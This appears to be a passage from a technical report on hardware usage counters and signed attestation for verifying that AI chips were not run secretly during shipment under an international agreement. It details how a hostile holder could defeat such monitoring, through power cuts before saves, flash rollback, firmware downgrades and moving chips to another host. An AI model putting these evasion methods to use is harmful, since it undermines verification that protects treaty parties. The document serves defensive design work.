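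The service provides little data during a transfer, because a chip sends nothing while it is in a crate or running on a server that lacks either the program or a connection to NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware similarly notes that the service may do little to stop smugglers because it is voluntary. It could still catch a firm that starts its servers in a warehouse with their usual software and network access. Data from before departure is also useful because it shows those chips' normal running time and error rates.

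### Intel's meter for paying customers

Intel faced a commercial version of the verifier's problem. Through its Intel On Demand programme, formerly Software Defined Silicon, it sold Xeon server processors with some features switched off, which customers could buy outright or pay for by use. These features included QuickAssist, which speeds up encryption and compression, and Software Guard Extensions, which isolates sensitive programs. Customers who paid by use had the processors in their own buildings and a reason to understate what they owed, so Intel needed a meter they could not easily adjust.

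Box (2022), in *platform/x86/intel/sdsi*, added support for reading this meter to Linux. The reading comes as a meter certificate, whose fields Intel documents in full. The certificate starts with a fixed marker, a version number, the processor's inventory number, the length of a counter tick in milliseconds (1,000 by default) and the length of the data. The main counter follows, which measures the processor's time under power and which Intel describes as "ever incrementing". It has 32 bits, so at one tick per second it would take 136 years to reach its maximum. The remaining fields are pairs, each with a code for a paid feature and that feature's count.

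A verifier could compare two certificates like these, with invented values:

| Field | Departure | Arrival | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory number (shortened) | 7A41 | 7A41 | None |
| Counter tick | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms | None |
| Time under power | 40,003,200 | 40,262,400 | 259,200 |
| Feature CC02 | 9,993,600 | 10,166,400 | 172,800 |

The inventory numbers match, which indicates that both readings came from the same processor. It had power for 259,200 seconds, or three days, between the readings, and the feature's count rose by two days. If the holder had declared one 20-minute test, nearly all of that time would be unexplained.

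On request, the processor can also report a signed hash of the memory region that stores the original certificate, so a verifier can detect an edited copy. Intel used an existing industry standard for this exchange, in which the verifier sends a fresh challenge. Intel's documented commands let software read the meter and install licences, but none resets the main counter.

The weak point is that the signed record changes infrequently. According to Box (2024), in *platform/x86/intel/sdsi*, the record that a verifier can check is updated only every eight hours, and the alternative is an "untested snapshot" of the current values. Wear is a likely reason for the long interval, because the processor keeps the record in memory that tolerates a limited number of updates, with warning flags at 50, 75 and 90 percent of that limit. Saving every eight hours takes about 1,100 writes a year, compared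 with more than 31 million for saving every second.

Saving every eight hours was probably good enough for billing, but it would be too infrequent for AI chips. In eight hours, 1,000 H100s could perform about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, nearly three times the monitoring level. If a power cut also erased the unfinished period, a holder could repeatedly run the chips for just under eight hours and then cut the power. The same signed certificate would come close to what the parties need if the count were saved more often or survived power cuts.

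Intel's meter is also on the wrong component for this job, since a holder could run the AI chips from a host without the metered Xeon.

The programme seems to have ended. Intel archived the public code repository on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* adds that Intel has removed most of the documents from its website. It infers from this and the end of software support that Intel has abandoned the programme. It also reports that customers disliked paying again for circuits already in their processors. It is unclear whether many customers ever used the service, so few may ever have tried to cheat the meter.

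### What the readings prove against different holders

The table sets out the main counters side by side. The server log is described as it usually works, since makers differ.

| Counter | What makes it rise | Where it is stored | Survives power loss? | Signed? | Who can reset it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA running time | Each second with the driver loaded | Black-box record in the infoROM | Yes, at least up to the last save | No | No reset option in nvidia-smi |
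| NVIDIA energy total | Energy use | Not specified | No, restarts with the driver | No | Anyone who can reload the driver |
| NVIDIA lifetime memory errors | Each detected error | The infoROM | Yes | No | Administrator before the A100 generation; no supported way since |
| NVIDIA process accounting | Each program run | A buffer that overwrites old entries | Not specified | No | Administrator |
| Server management log | Server power-ups and faults | The server's main board | Usually | Varies | Usually an administrator |
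| Intel On Demand meter | Time under power | Wear-limited memory in the processor | Yes, up to the last eight-hour update | Hash signed on request | No documented command |

These counters can help an honest holder by supporting its account. Suppose it declares a 20-minute customs test and the running time rises by 1,260 seconds (21 minutes). The extra minute could easily be start-up and shutdown, which the agreed limit should allow for.

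An unchanged reading of NVIDIA's running time is fairly strong evidence that the careless firm did not run its chips in transit. Someone who lends idle chips to a colleague for two weeks will almost certainly use the standard driver, which would add up to 1.2 million seconds to the total. If such a run had a 2 percent chance of leaving the total unchanged, an unchanged reading would lower the estimated probability of a run from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent. The verifier could get this assurance now with an up-to-date driver and a trusted host.

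A hostile holder can falsify the same reading, for example by modifying the driver or rewriting the infoROM. Such software changes don't require a state laboratory. Reading several counters together helps a little, because a holder may restore one and forget another. For example, a chip deserves closer inspection if its lifetime error total has risen but its running time is unchanged. However, a competent adversary would restore the whole infoROM, which would make the two totals consistent.

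## Building a usage counter that cannot be turned back

A hostile holder can easily get around the counters on today's chips by running the chip without the software that counts, cutting the power before the chip saves the count, or restoring an old copy of the memory. A manufacturer that designed a counter to serve as evidence could make all three much harder. It would have to decide what the chip counts, when the chip writes each mark, and what kind of memory holds the marks.

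### What to count

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists seven quantities that a meter could track: uses of the floating-point circuits, uses of the integer circuits, data sent to memory, data sent to other AI chips, data sent to the host, energy, and clock cycles. It would be simpler to count the number of times the chip starts or the seconds it is powered on.

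Counting operations would suit the agreement, because the parties state their limit B in operations, but a counter could miss some of them. An AI chip does arithmetic in several number formats on more than one kind of circuit, so a meter on the floating-point circuits would miss a model running in integers. Counting data traffic between chips has a similar weakness, since a chip working alone sends nothing to its neighbours.

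A count of powered-on seconds has no such gap, because a chip can't compute without power. Like NVIDIA's running time, it includes idle time, but that doesn't help someone hide that the chip was used.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, measures usage in clock cycles for a design in which chips stop working without a licence. Cycles follow usage time closely, every AI chip can count them, and a chip probably has several clocks that it can check against each other. The cycle count also limits how much arithmetic the chip could have done. An H100 at its peak does about a million 8-bit operations per cycle, so 10¹³ cycles can't yield more than about 10¹⁹ operations, even if the holder runs the chip above its rated speed to get more work out of each second. The counter has to follow the clock that drives the arithmetic circuits, not a slower one elsewhere on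 the board.

Starts are the easiest to count, but a start count works best alongside a count of cycles or seconds, which gives the length of each session. Having two meters also makes tampering riskier. If the cycle count implies 40 hours of running but the powered-on total is three hours, either a meter is broken or somebody has tampered with one.

### Writing the mark before the work

A chip that writes each mark at the end of a block of running has the same weakness as a meter that saves every eight hours: the holder can cut the power just before each save. To prevent this, the chip has to write the mark at the beginning. With blocks of 2.8 hours, the allowance per chip in a shipment of 1,000 H100s, the steps are:

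1. The chip starts with its arithmetic circuits switched off.
2. It writes a mark for the coming 2.8-hour block.
3. It reads the mark back to check that the write worked.
4. It switches the arithmetic circuits on.
5. Before the block ends, it writes the next mark, and it stops if the write fails.

The holder now gains nothing by cutting the power, because the chip has already recorded the whole block. In Petrie's design, the chip likewise records a licence as used before adding its allowance, and any unused allowance disappears when the power goes off.

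A count built this way can overstate the running time but not understate it, so a chip with M new marks ran for at most M × 2.8 hours. Even a five-minute customs test adds a full mark, so the verifier must accept one mark for each declared start. The holder could then declare a five-minute test and run the chip for the whole 2.8 hours. Doing this with all 1,000 H100s would use up the shipment's entire allowance of 10²² FLOP. Parties that expect up to four starts per chip should therefore make each block a quarter as long, or about 42 minutes.

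The third step matters because a write can be weak. According to Synopsys' *Achieving Reliable and Secure SoC Designs with Advanced OTP IP*, an article by a supplier of one-time-programmable memory, an antifuse that forms an incomplete conducting path may later look unused. The chip can guard against this by checking each new mark against a stricter threshold than it uses for ordinary reading. Writing at a higher voltage is a poor alternative because, as Synopsys warns, it can set neighbouring cells by accident. An honest holder would then have marks it can't explain. Filling the cells strictly in order also helps, because a faded mark then leaves a gap with later marks beyond it, and only the most recent mark could fade unnoticed.

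If firmware carries out these steps, they are only as reliable as the check on the firmware. A circuit that keeps the arithmetic units off until the read-back succeeds would be stronger, because the holder would have to alter the hardware to skip the read-back.

### Why a genuine record can still be an old one

A chip with little secure memory might keep its usage record in ordinary flash on the board and sign it. Suppose the record is 412 blocks at departure. The holder copies the flash, runs the chip for 14 days until the record reaches 533, then restores the copy. The old record's signature is still valid, and the inspector's nonce doesn't reveal the rollback, because the chip signs a fresh answer containing the restored number.

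*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), a paper on cloud software, calls old data restored in place of newer data "authentic yet stale". *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the danger with a bank account that holds 300. Its owner pays out 100 and then 200, restarts the program with the first saved balance, and has 300 to spend again. The program in *ROTE* runs in one of Intel's trusted execution environments, but *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that these protect a program only while it runs. Once the power is off, as it is throughout a chip's journey in a crate, somebody can return the stored data to an older version without detection.

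The standard remedy is to tie the record to a small monotonic counter. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* describes the usual steps. When the data changes, the processor hashes all of it and signs the hash together with the counter's current value. When a program later reads the data, it checks the signature and confirms that the number in the record equals the counter. If the counter stands at 88 and a restored record contains 87, the program rejects the record. The record can be any length and sit in cheap, unprotected memory. Only the counter needs protection, and the hardware must prevent anyone from lowering it.

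A power cut between saving the record and raising the counter can still leave the two numbers mismatched on an honest holder's chip. To handle this, the chip can save the new record with the next number, then raise the counter, and only then compute. If the record is one step ahead after an interruption, the chip raises the counter to match. It has not yet done any computing for that step, so the holder gains nothing by interrupting it on purpose.

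Systems that save in batches have a larger gap. *CVM-Store* (2026) describes storage for cloud programs whose host machine might be hostile. The host can always roll the storage back to the last batch that a trusted outside party has confirmed. In the slower of two modes, the program waits for confirmation before making more changes, and a crash loses at most one batch. The faster mode doesn't wait, and a crash can lose two batches. The delay matters to cloud operators, but an AI chip that writes once every few hours can easily wait for confirmation.

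### The iPhone experiment

A dispute between the FBI and Apple led to a public demonstration of rollback on a real product. The FBI recovered a locked iPhone 5c from a terrorism suspect in December 2015. The phone imposed growing delays after several wrong passcodes and could erase its data after ten. Several technologists suggested restoring the phone's memory to regain the used attempts. The FBI's director, James Comey, said this didn't work.

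Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, showed that an iPhone 5c's count of wrong passcode guesses could be turned back. The phone kept the count in a flash memory chip separate from the processor. Skorobogatov had physical possession of a phone, soldering skills, and less than $100 of parts from an electronics distributor. After every six wrong guesses, he restored the chip's saved contents, and the phone allowed six more. Each round took 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take about 40 hours. Preparing working copies of the chip in advance would cut this to about 20 hours. A six-digit code would take up to three months.

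The method didn't need the secret key inside the phone's processor, so the key stayed secret. The memory's undocumented protocol and hidden storage areas caused delays, and the first copies wouldn't start the phone. Skorobogatov judged that most of these obstacles came from obscurity rather than well-planned security. Wear was a more serious limit on rewriting the original memory chip. A search for a four-digit passcode needs at most 1,667 rewrites, but a six-digit search needs more than 160,000, which would very likely destroy the chip.

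Wear would not protect a usage record in flash beside an AI chip, because hiding a secret run takes only one restoration per chip, at the end, compared with up to 1,667 on one phone. The holder has to repeat this for every chip it used, which is slow if it means removing parts from a thousand boards and much faster if software can rewrite the memory. For phones, Skorobogatov recommends stronger authentication between the processor and its memory, including a challenge and response to prevent replay.

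### Old firmware with a valid signature

The holder can also roll back the firmware. Suppose the manufacturer introduces the usage counter in version 8. Version 7 has a genuine signature but doesn't count usage. If the chip still accepts version 7, the holder can install it for the journey, run the chip, and reinstall version 8 before arrival.

Rollback protection stops this only if the chip's stored minimum version, its ratchet, has risen to 8. Petrie notes that either the factory or the owner has to raise it, the owner doing so after installing the update, and that the verifier should then check its value. A chip can run version 8 while its ratchet still permits version 7, so the departure reading should include a signed value for the ratchet as well as the current version. Manufacturers may have to add this value to their attestation reports.

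Any release with a flaw stays usable on a chip until the ratchet passes it, and nobody can update an unpowered chip in transit. If a researcher publishes a flaw in version 8 while the chips are in a warehouse, the holder can exploit it for the rest of the transfer interval. The verifier would have to treat counts from those chips as weaker evidence from the date of publication, or earlier if the holder might have found the flaw first.

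Many chips already contain counters that can only go up. Petrie quotes NVIDIA's product brief for one H100 model, which lists rollback protection, and infers that the chip must have memory that an attacker can't easily change. Trusted Firmware-A's *Runtime Security Engine (RSE)* describes a security processor in Arm's reference design with three such counters, one for each of three groups of firmware. Other software can have the processor read or raise a counter, but the documented interface has no command for lowering one. A usage counter could be added as a fourth, though it would need to be much longer. The processor also keeps a running hash of the firmware it loads, but every reset clears the hash, so it can't show whether the chip was started before the last reset.

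### Where to keep the marks

Four kinds of storage could hold the count, and they fail in different ways.

**One-time-programmable bits** keep their value without power, battery or network. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes an electronic fuse as a thin strip of metal or silicon that breaks when the chip applies a voltage, and an antifuse as starting with high resistance and forming a permanent conducting path when programmed. Both types need raised voltages and sizeable supporting circuits. Their main drawback for a usage counter is that each bit can be programmed only once, so the bits run out. Whether a laboratory could read or alter them by opening the chip is a separate question about physical attacks.

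**Replay-protected flash** has its own counter and answers only signed commands. Intel's *RPMC Support Using eSPI OOB (eRPMC) Architecture Specification* (2025) describes a version for the small controllers on computer main boards. During manufacturing, the maker writes a 256-bit root key into the device, which accepts a permanent key only once and never reveals it. At each power-up, the processor and the device derive a temporary key from the root key and use it to sign their messages. The processor can then read or raise a counter. The specification allows 4 to 256 counters, has no command to lower one, and rules out any bypass through test modes.

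A holder might try to replace the flash with a new device whose counter is at zero, but the new device wouldn't have the right key. Blocking the commands also fails if the AI chip waits for a signed confirmation before it computes. The scheme's weak point is the shared key, because anyone who obtains it, perhaps from the factory, can imitate the device and report any count.

An earlier Intel design shows that a counter that cannot be turned back can still be deleted. Processors with Software Guard Extensions gave protected programs monotonic counters but stored them outside the processor, in the flash memory that also holds the computer's start-up software. Matetic and colleagues found that removing the main board's battery or reinstalling Intel's support software deleted every counter. The memory also wore out after about 1.05 million writes. One write per minute would wear it out in two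 years, but one every 2.8 hours would take more than three centuries. For a usage counter, then, deletion is the bigger problem. A verifier has to treat a missing counter as a failed check, not as a new counter starting from zero.

**Battery-backed memory** doesn't wear out in the same way, so the chip can update it every second. The battery can also run tamper sensors and a clock, which would let the chip date its starts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests supplying chips with power continuously, even during shipment, and compares this to keeping goods refrigerated. But if the battery runs out, the count is lost, and the verifier can't tell an honest holder with a flat battery from a cheat who removed the battery. A sensible design would store the chip's signing key in the same memory, so that a chip that loses power can't sign anything when it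 arrives and the inspector knows to examine it. The verifier would also need to know how often these batteries fail. If one in a thousand failed during a three-month storage period, a shipment of 10,000 chips would include about ten that had lost their counts without any cheating.

**Counters on other machines** avoid the need for secure memory in each device. In the ROTE system, a program that changes its data also sends its new counter value to a group of other machines. After a restart, it asks them for the latest value and compares the answers with its stored record. Matetic and colleagues calculate the size of the group as

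n = f + 2u + 1

where f is the number of machines an attacker may have compromised and u is the number that may be unreachable or restarting. A group that can tolerate one compromised machine and two unreachable ones needs six machines. On a local network, an update took only one or two milliseconds, compared with 80 to 250 milliseconds for Intel's built-in counters. According to Matetic and colleagues, an attacker can defeat the system only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state.

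That condition offers some assurance in a data centre with several owners, but none in a shipment. If the group consists of the other chips in the crates, a single holder has all of them, without power, and can reset the whole group. If the machines belong to the verifier, the holder can't reset them, but a chip that runs offline never reports to them. The designer can close this gap by preventing the chip from computing until it has contacted those machines, but the counter then becomes a form of operating licence. Keshavarzi and colleagues also use a group of machines, in a method that recovers from rollbacks without any trusted counter. It works only if rollbacks don't happen too often, and a hostile holder can cause them whenever it likes.

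| Storage | Room for marks | Behaviour during the journey | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time-programmable bits | Tens or hundreds on existing chips, millions on new ones | Keeps marks without power | Bits run out |
| Replay-protected flash | About a million writes, if it wears like Intel's earlier counters | Keeps the count without power | A leaked key allows false counts |
| Battery-backed memory | No practical limit | Keeps the count while the battery lasts | A flat or missing battery erases it |
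| Counters on other machines | No practical limit | Other machines keep the last value reported | An offline chip reports nothing |

One-time-programmable bits are the most convincing choice for a chip that spends weeks without power while held by someone who might cheat. Replay-protected flash is the second most convincing, and it can store finer detail.

### Recorders for exposing recycled chips

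Years ago, engineers proposed building permanent usage recorders into chips to catch a different kind of fraud, in which dealers remove chips from discarded equipment, clean them up and sell them as new. A buyer can't easily see the difference, but the recorder would reveal earlier use. *Low-cost on-chip structures for combating die and IC recycling* (Guin, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) presents a set of such circuits, including versions with fuses and antifuses.

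In *Detection of Counterfeited ICs Via On-Chip Sensor and Post-Fabrication Authentication Policy*, Kim, Tan and colleagues (2019) describe the antifuse type, in which an ordinary counter adds up clock cycles or related events and the chip logs the total in antifuse memory so that nobody can erase it. They object that this design takes up a lot of space on the chip, especially if it has to measure use precisely, and that it gives a poor estimate of wear because it ignores temperature. The temperature objection doesn't apply to a chip in transit, because the verifier wants to know how long the chip ran, regardless of temperature.

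The space objection is also weaker for AI chips. Recyclers' targets include small, cheap chips, on which a few thousand extra memory cells and their high-voltage circuits take up noticeable space, but an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. Synopsys' *Scalability, Security and Reliability with One-Time Programmable Non-Volatile Memory* describes uses of antifuse memory ranging from a few bits to several megabits, so the amount a usage counter needs is well within what suppliers sell.

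A recorder for AI chips needs finer time resolution than one for detecting recycled chips. A recycled chip has typically run for months or years, so detecting a few days of use is good enough. For an AI chip in a shipment of 1,000, the recorder needs to detect a few hours of use. It would also have to write each mark in advance, so that a power cut can't erase the record of a session.

The idea also has no track record. *Silicon Dating* (2020) reports that its authors knew of no systems with purpose-built hardware for detecting ageing or use. AI chip makers would therefore be adapting a research proposal, although they would build it from memory cells that the industry already uses for keys and serial numbers.

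### The bit budget

With one-time-programmable memory, the designer must provide at the factory every mark that the chip will ever need. Five years is about 158 million seconds. If the chip runs all that time and uses one bit per 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, it needs about 15,800 bits. Larger shipments and faster chips need shorter blocks and therefore more bits:

| Shipment whose hidden work must stay below 10²² FLOP | Running time per bit | Bits for five years |
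|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 15,800 |
| 1,000 Rubin chips | 19 minutes | 138,000 |
| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 158,000 |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 seconds | 1.6 million |

Each start also uses up part of a block, so the total needs one extra bit per start, or about 1,800 bits for a chip that restarts every day. Dividing the blocks by four to allow for four declared starts would raise the first figure to about 63,000. Even so, the bit counts in every row of the table except perhaps the last look modest for a new chip.

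Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. Spreading 200 bits over five years gives one bit per nine days of running. In nine days, 1,000 H100s could perform about 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 80 times the amount the parties wanted to detect.

Counting starts takes far fewer bits, about 260 over five years for a chip that starts once a week. If the holder has declared no starts, the count is an excellent way to detect a violation, because any new bit indicates one. It is a poor measure of how serious the violation was, since a single unexplained start could begin a session that lasts the whole transfer interval. For 1,000 H100s and 14 days, that is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Declared starts are a bigger problem, because the holder can describe a two-week run as a brief test and the count would be the same either way.

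A chip could save fuse bits by using one fuse per week of running and keeping the hours in ordinary flash, in a signed record tied to the fuse count. That record would be accurate for a careless firm, but a hostile holder could restore the flash to any earlier state from the same week. Against such a holder, the counter would still have a resolution of only one week.

A better way to save bits is to count in small steps only while the chips are moving. At departure, the inspector would send a signed command that puts the chip into a transit mode, and a second signed command would end that mode on arrival. Each command would use one bit. In transit mode, each start and each further 2.8 hours of running would use another. An honest holder who ran two short tests during a transfer would use four bits, so 100 spare bits would cover 25 such transfers. A holder who ran the chip for 14 days without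 a break would need about 121 bits, and the chip would have to stop computing when it ran out. This scheme might fit on existing chips as a firmware update, provided that firmware can access their spare fuses and that only the inspector's command can end the mode.

Chips already contain monotonic counters and secure memories, but these may not withstand attempts to defeat verification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that designers built them with other attackers in mind, and that using them for verification would make them more attractive targets. Some of the testing is simple enough to start now. For example, a laboratory could interrupt the power at every stage of the start-up sequence, many thousands of times, and look for a session in which the chip computed something but the counter did not record it.

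## Taking signed readings at departure and arrival

The chip itself has to sign the counter reading, once before the journey and once after it. Otherwise, even if nobody can turn the counter back, the holder's host computer could change the number before the inspector sees it.

### The two readings, step by step

Suppose a chip's start counter is at 412 when the inspector arrives to clear it for transport.

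1. **Register the key.** Well before the transfer, the parties record each chip's public key next to its serial number. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, basic serial numbers don't hold up against an adversary. A private key inside the chip is much harder to copy, so registration stops the holder from presenting an unused chip in place of one that it ran.
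2. **Send a nonce.** The inspector sends a fresh random number, which rules out a recording of an old answer.
3. **Receive the signed state.** The chip returns its identity, the count of 412, its firmware hash and the nonce, all under one signature. The host can block this message but can't alter it.
4. **Check the certificates and the revocation list.** A chain of certificates links the chip's key to its manufacturer, and the revocation list names certificates that the manufacturer has withdrawn. These checks catch a program that imitates a chip with a key of its own, and a genuine key that the manufacturer knows has leaked.
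5. **Store the result.** Both parties keep a copy, so that neither can later dispute the departure value. The inspector then shuts the chip down.
6. **Repeat at arrival.** The inspector takes the second reading with a new nonce, before anybody else starts the chip.
7. **Compare.** The key and the firmware should be the same, and the count should have risen only by the declared starts plus the inspector's own. With no declared starts, the right answer is 413.

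The chip has to be present only for steps 2 and 3, so an inspector in a warehouse without internet access can take the signed answers away and check the certificates later, as long as the shipment is held until the checks are done.

The holder could hide use in transit by making the count read too low at arrival or too high at departure. If the chip reported 430 at departure when the true count was 412, the holder could start it 18 times on the way and the arrival reading would still look right. The verifier can guard against an inflated departure reading by comparing it with routine readings from the preceding months. If the holder blocks the reading at either end, the verifier should count that as a failed check.

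*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) already sets out a similar workflow for remotely checking the firmware and software on network equipment. An AI chip, however, lacks a usage count to put in the signed answer.

### What an NVIDIA report contains

The H100 can already do most of the signing and checking. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) pieces together how it does this from intercepted exchanges between an H100 and its driver. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. The chip signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret.

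Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. Two come from the chip and three from the driver, including the root certificate that the others depend on. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the checking software discards the driver's root and uses its own copy. It also uses an NVIDIA service to check whether each certificate is still valid.

The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block identifies the driver and firmware versions. The checking software downloads the expected hashes from NVIDIA and compares them with those in the report. A single mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

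None of the documented fields records past use. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that the checking software can report about a chip, including whether the nonce matched, whether the certificates are valid, which driver and firmware the chip is running, and whether secure boot and the debugging facilities are on. None is a count of starts, a running time or a date of last use. The 64 hashes are unlikely to cover a usage record either, because a number that rose with use would change its hash, which would then stop matching NVIDIA's list. A record that NVIDIA's reference files don't cover could be an exception.

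The omission makes sense given the report's purpose. A customer who rents a chip wants to know that its firmware is genuine today, and doesn't much care what the chip did last month. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) mentions shipping only to say that hardware vendors give buyers ways to detect meaningful modification in transit. A chip that was run in a warehouse for three months without being modified would pass those checks.

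The report can still identify the chip if the inspector registers the right key. Gu and colleagues' 2026 paper describes the chip as mixing firmware measurements into the attestation key. If so, a firmware update could change the key. An earlier version of the study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), instead describes measurements of security fuses that NVIDIA sets at the factory. NVIDIA's software checks a firmware identifier in the certificate against the report, which fits the later account better. The safest course is to register both the identity key and the attestation key, use the identity key to recognise the chip, and require the holder to explain any change in the attestation key.

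A fuse that changes after a chip leaves the factory can already affect the signed report. An NVIDIA advisory describes a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels by programming fuses. The repair alters the measurements, and drivers older than version r550.127.05 wrongly fail the repaired chip. Fuses that record usage might also affect the report, but a hash would show only that something had changed, and the verifier needs the count itself.

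### The reset count and clock in a server's security chip

Many server main boards carry a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a small security chip that holds keys and signs statements about the state of the machine. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry specification for these chips, requires every such statement to include four values about the machine's history:

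- The reset count rises by one at each full start.
- The restart count rises when the machine resumes from sleep, and on a few similar events. It returns to zero at each full start.
- The clock advances only while the TPM has power.
- The safe flag shows whether the clock might be repeating a value that it gave before.

The specification has been revised since 2019, most recently in March 2026, according to Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*. wolfSSL's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO*, a software documentation page from August 2026, includes the same four values.

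The Trusted Computing Group justifies the reset count with an example that closely resembles a secret run in transit. A machine produces a good report, switches to untrusted software, does something, restarts and produces another good report. Without the count, comparing the two reports would not reveal that anything had happened between them.

In the example below, which uses invented values, the holder has declared no starts. The inspector reads the TPM at departure and shuts the server down properly one minute later. On arrival, the inspector starts the server and takes the second reading five minutes later.

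| Value | Departure | Clean arrival | Arrival after an unexplained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset count | 212 | 213 | 214 |
| Restart count | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 5,000 h 0 min | 5,000 h 6 min | 5,009 h 26 min |
| Clock safe? | Yes | Yes | No |

In the clean case, the inspector starting the server accounts for the extra reset, and the two inspections account for the six minutes. In the other case, somebody started the server one additional time and ran it for at least 9 hours and 20 minutes.

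The unsafe flag means the true figure may be higher. To limit wear, a TPM may copy its clock to permanent memory as rarely as every 2²² milliseconds, or about 70 minutes. A proper shutdown saves the exact value, but after a power cut the clock resumes from the last saved value, and the flag reads "no" until the next save. The server in the example may therefore have run for up to 10 hours and 30 minutes. In that time, 125 such servers with a total of 1,000 H100s could have performed 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly four times the draft treaty's monitoring level.

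A holder who cut the power before every save could keep the clock almost still. Each of those sessions would add to the reset count, though, so the verifier can still calculate a limit:

hidden running time ≤ unexplained rise in the clock + 70 minutes × unexplained starts

For 1,000 H100s, each unexplained start adds about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to what the holder might have done.

The flag is evidence by itself, because the inspector ended the departure session properly and only a later session could have ended in a power cut. The flag returns to "yes" once the server has been on for about 70 minutes, so the inspector should read it soon after starting the server, but not in the first second or so, when some TPMs always report an unsafe clock. At departure, the inspector must not read the clock again after giving the shutdown command, because doing so cancels the TPM's record of a proper shutdown.

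The clock is a fairly crude measure of running time. Somebody with the TPM's administrative passwords can make it run up to 32.5 percent slow, so ten hours on the clock could be almost fifteen actual hours. Server software also commonly moves the clock forward at start-up to make up for time without power. This would add the whole journey to the reading, so the parties would have to switch it off.

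The only way to set the clock back is to clear the TPM for a new owner, which returns both the clock and the reset count to zero and makes the previous owner's keys unusable. If the inspector has the readings signed with one of those keys, a cleared TPM can't produce the arrival signature. The inspector needs the same key at both ends anyway, because the TPM adds a constant, different for each key, to the reset and restart counts to protect its owner's privacy. Only the difference between two counts signed with the same key is meaningful. For example, a reset count of 212 might appear as 3,501,212 and the next as 3,501,213.

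### Why the record has to be inside the accelerator

A TPM's readings describe the server's main board. If the holder moves the eight AI chips into another server, runs them for ten days and puts them back, the original TPM will show the same values as in the clean case above. In that time, 1,000 H100s could do 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP of unrecorded work. Intel's signed usage meter has the same weakness because it is in the host processor, and chips that travel without a server have no TPM.

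The natural fix is to put the TPM's four values into the accelerator's own signed report. The H100 already has much of what this requires. Gu and colleagues describe several small security processors inside the chip, and a separate controller on some boards that checks the firmware before the chip starts. Finding a place to store the values is harder. The chip can store its confidential-computing setting in rewritable memory attached to it, but a usage count kept there could be rolled back, unlike one-time-programmable marks inside the chip.

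A clock that loses up to 70 minutes at each power cut would also be too coarse for a shipment of 10,000 H100s, where the allowance is only 17 minutes per chip.

### Boot logs chained by hashes

A log can add the firmware version and the stated reason for each start to a bare count. To make the log hard to edit, the chip computes a new hash at each start from the previous hash and the new entry:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

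Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. At departure, the chip signs h₄₁₂ and the verifier stores it. At arrival, the holder hands over the later entries. The verifier computes the hashes forward from h₄₁₂ and compares the result with the latest hash that the chip signs. Changing, removing or reordering any entry gives a different result.

The holder can therefore keep the log itself on an ordinary disk. TPMs already record selected commands this way. According to the Trusted Computing Group, an untrusted party keeps the log, while the TPM keeps a running hash that shows whether anyone has tampered with the log.

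Cutting off the end of the log is more likely to work. Suppose start 413 was a declared customs test, start 414 was a secret run, and start 415 is the inspector's. If the holder only withholds the entry for 414, the verifier's result won't match the chip's latest hash. But if the chip keeps that hash in rewritable memory, the holder can restore the memory to its state after the customs test. The inspector's start then becomes the next entry, and the chain looks intact, with two new entries since departure. A start counter in fuses would have risen by three, one more than the log shows, which would reveal the secret run.

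The counter matters even more when the log is empty. A log with no entries since departure could mean that the chip never started or that somebody erased everything, and the hashes alone can't show which. The TPM specification therefore adds an audit counter that rises whenever a new log begins, so that nobody can dismiss a missing log as irrelevant. An unexpected power cut erases the TPM's running hash but not this counter. The holder could then give the verifier a log that can't be checked, but the counter would still show that a log had existed. To avoid losing the hash, an accelerator should save each new value, like the usage mark, before it begins computing.

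All this assumes that the firmware writes an accurate entry every time. Baker and colleagues think secure boot may be able to stop an operator from deleting signed certificates of what a chip computed, or from never producing them. The same would apply to start records if whoever approves the firmware is honest.

### Trusting the manufacturer

For NVIDIA's chips, NVIDIA approves the firmware. It also certifies the keys and runs the services that supply revocation answers and expected hashes. A verifier who trusts NVIDIA gets a convenient system. A rival state has to ask what NVIDIA could do if its government ordered it to help:

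| What the manufacturer may control | What it could do | What would limit this |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a chip's private key | Sign any count in that chip's name | Having the chip generate its key during registration |
| The key that signs certificates | Certify a simulated chip with a clean history | Accepting only keys that both sides have registered |
| The key that signs firmware | Approve firmware that runs the chip without counting | Requiring both sides' approval, or counting in circuits that firmware can't bypass |
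| Revocation and reference services | Make an honest chip fail or a doctored one pass | Having both sides keep their own copies of the answers |

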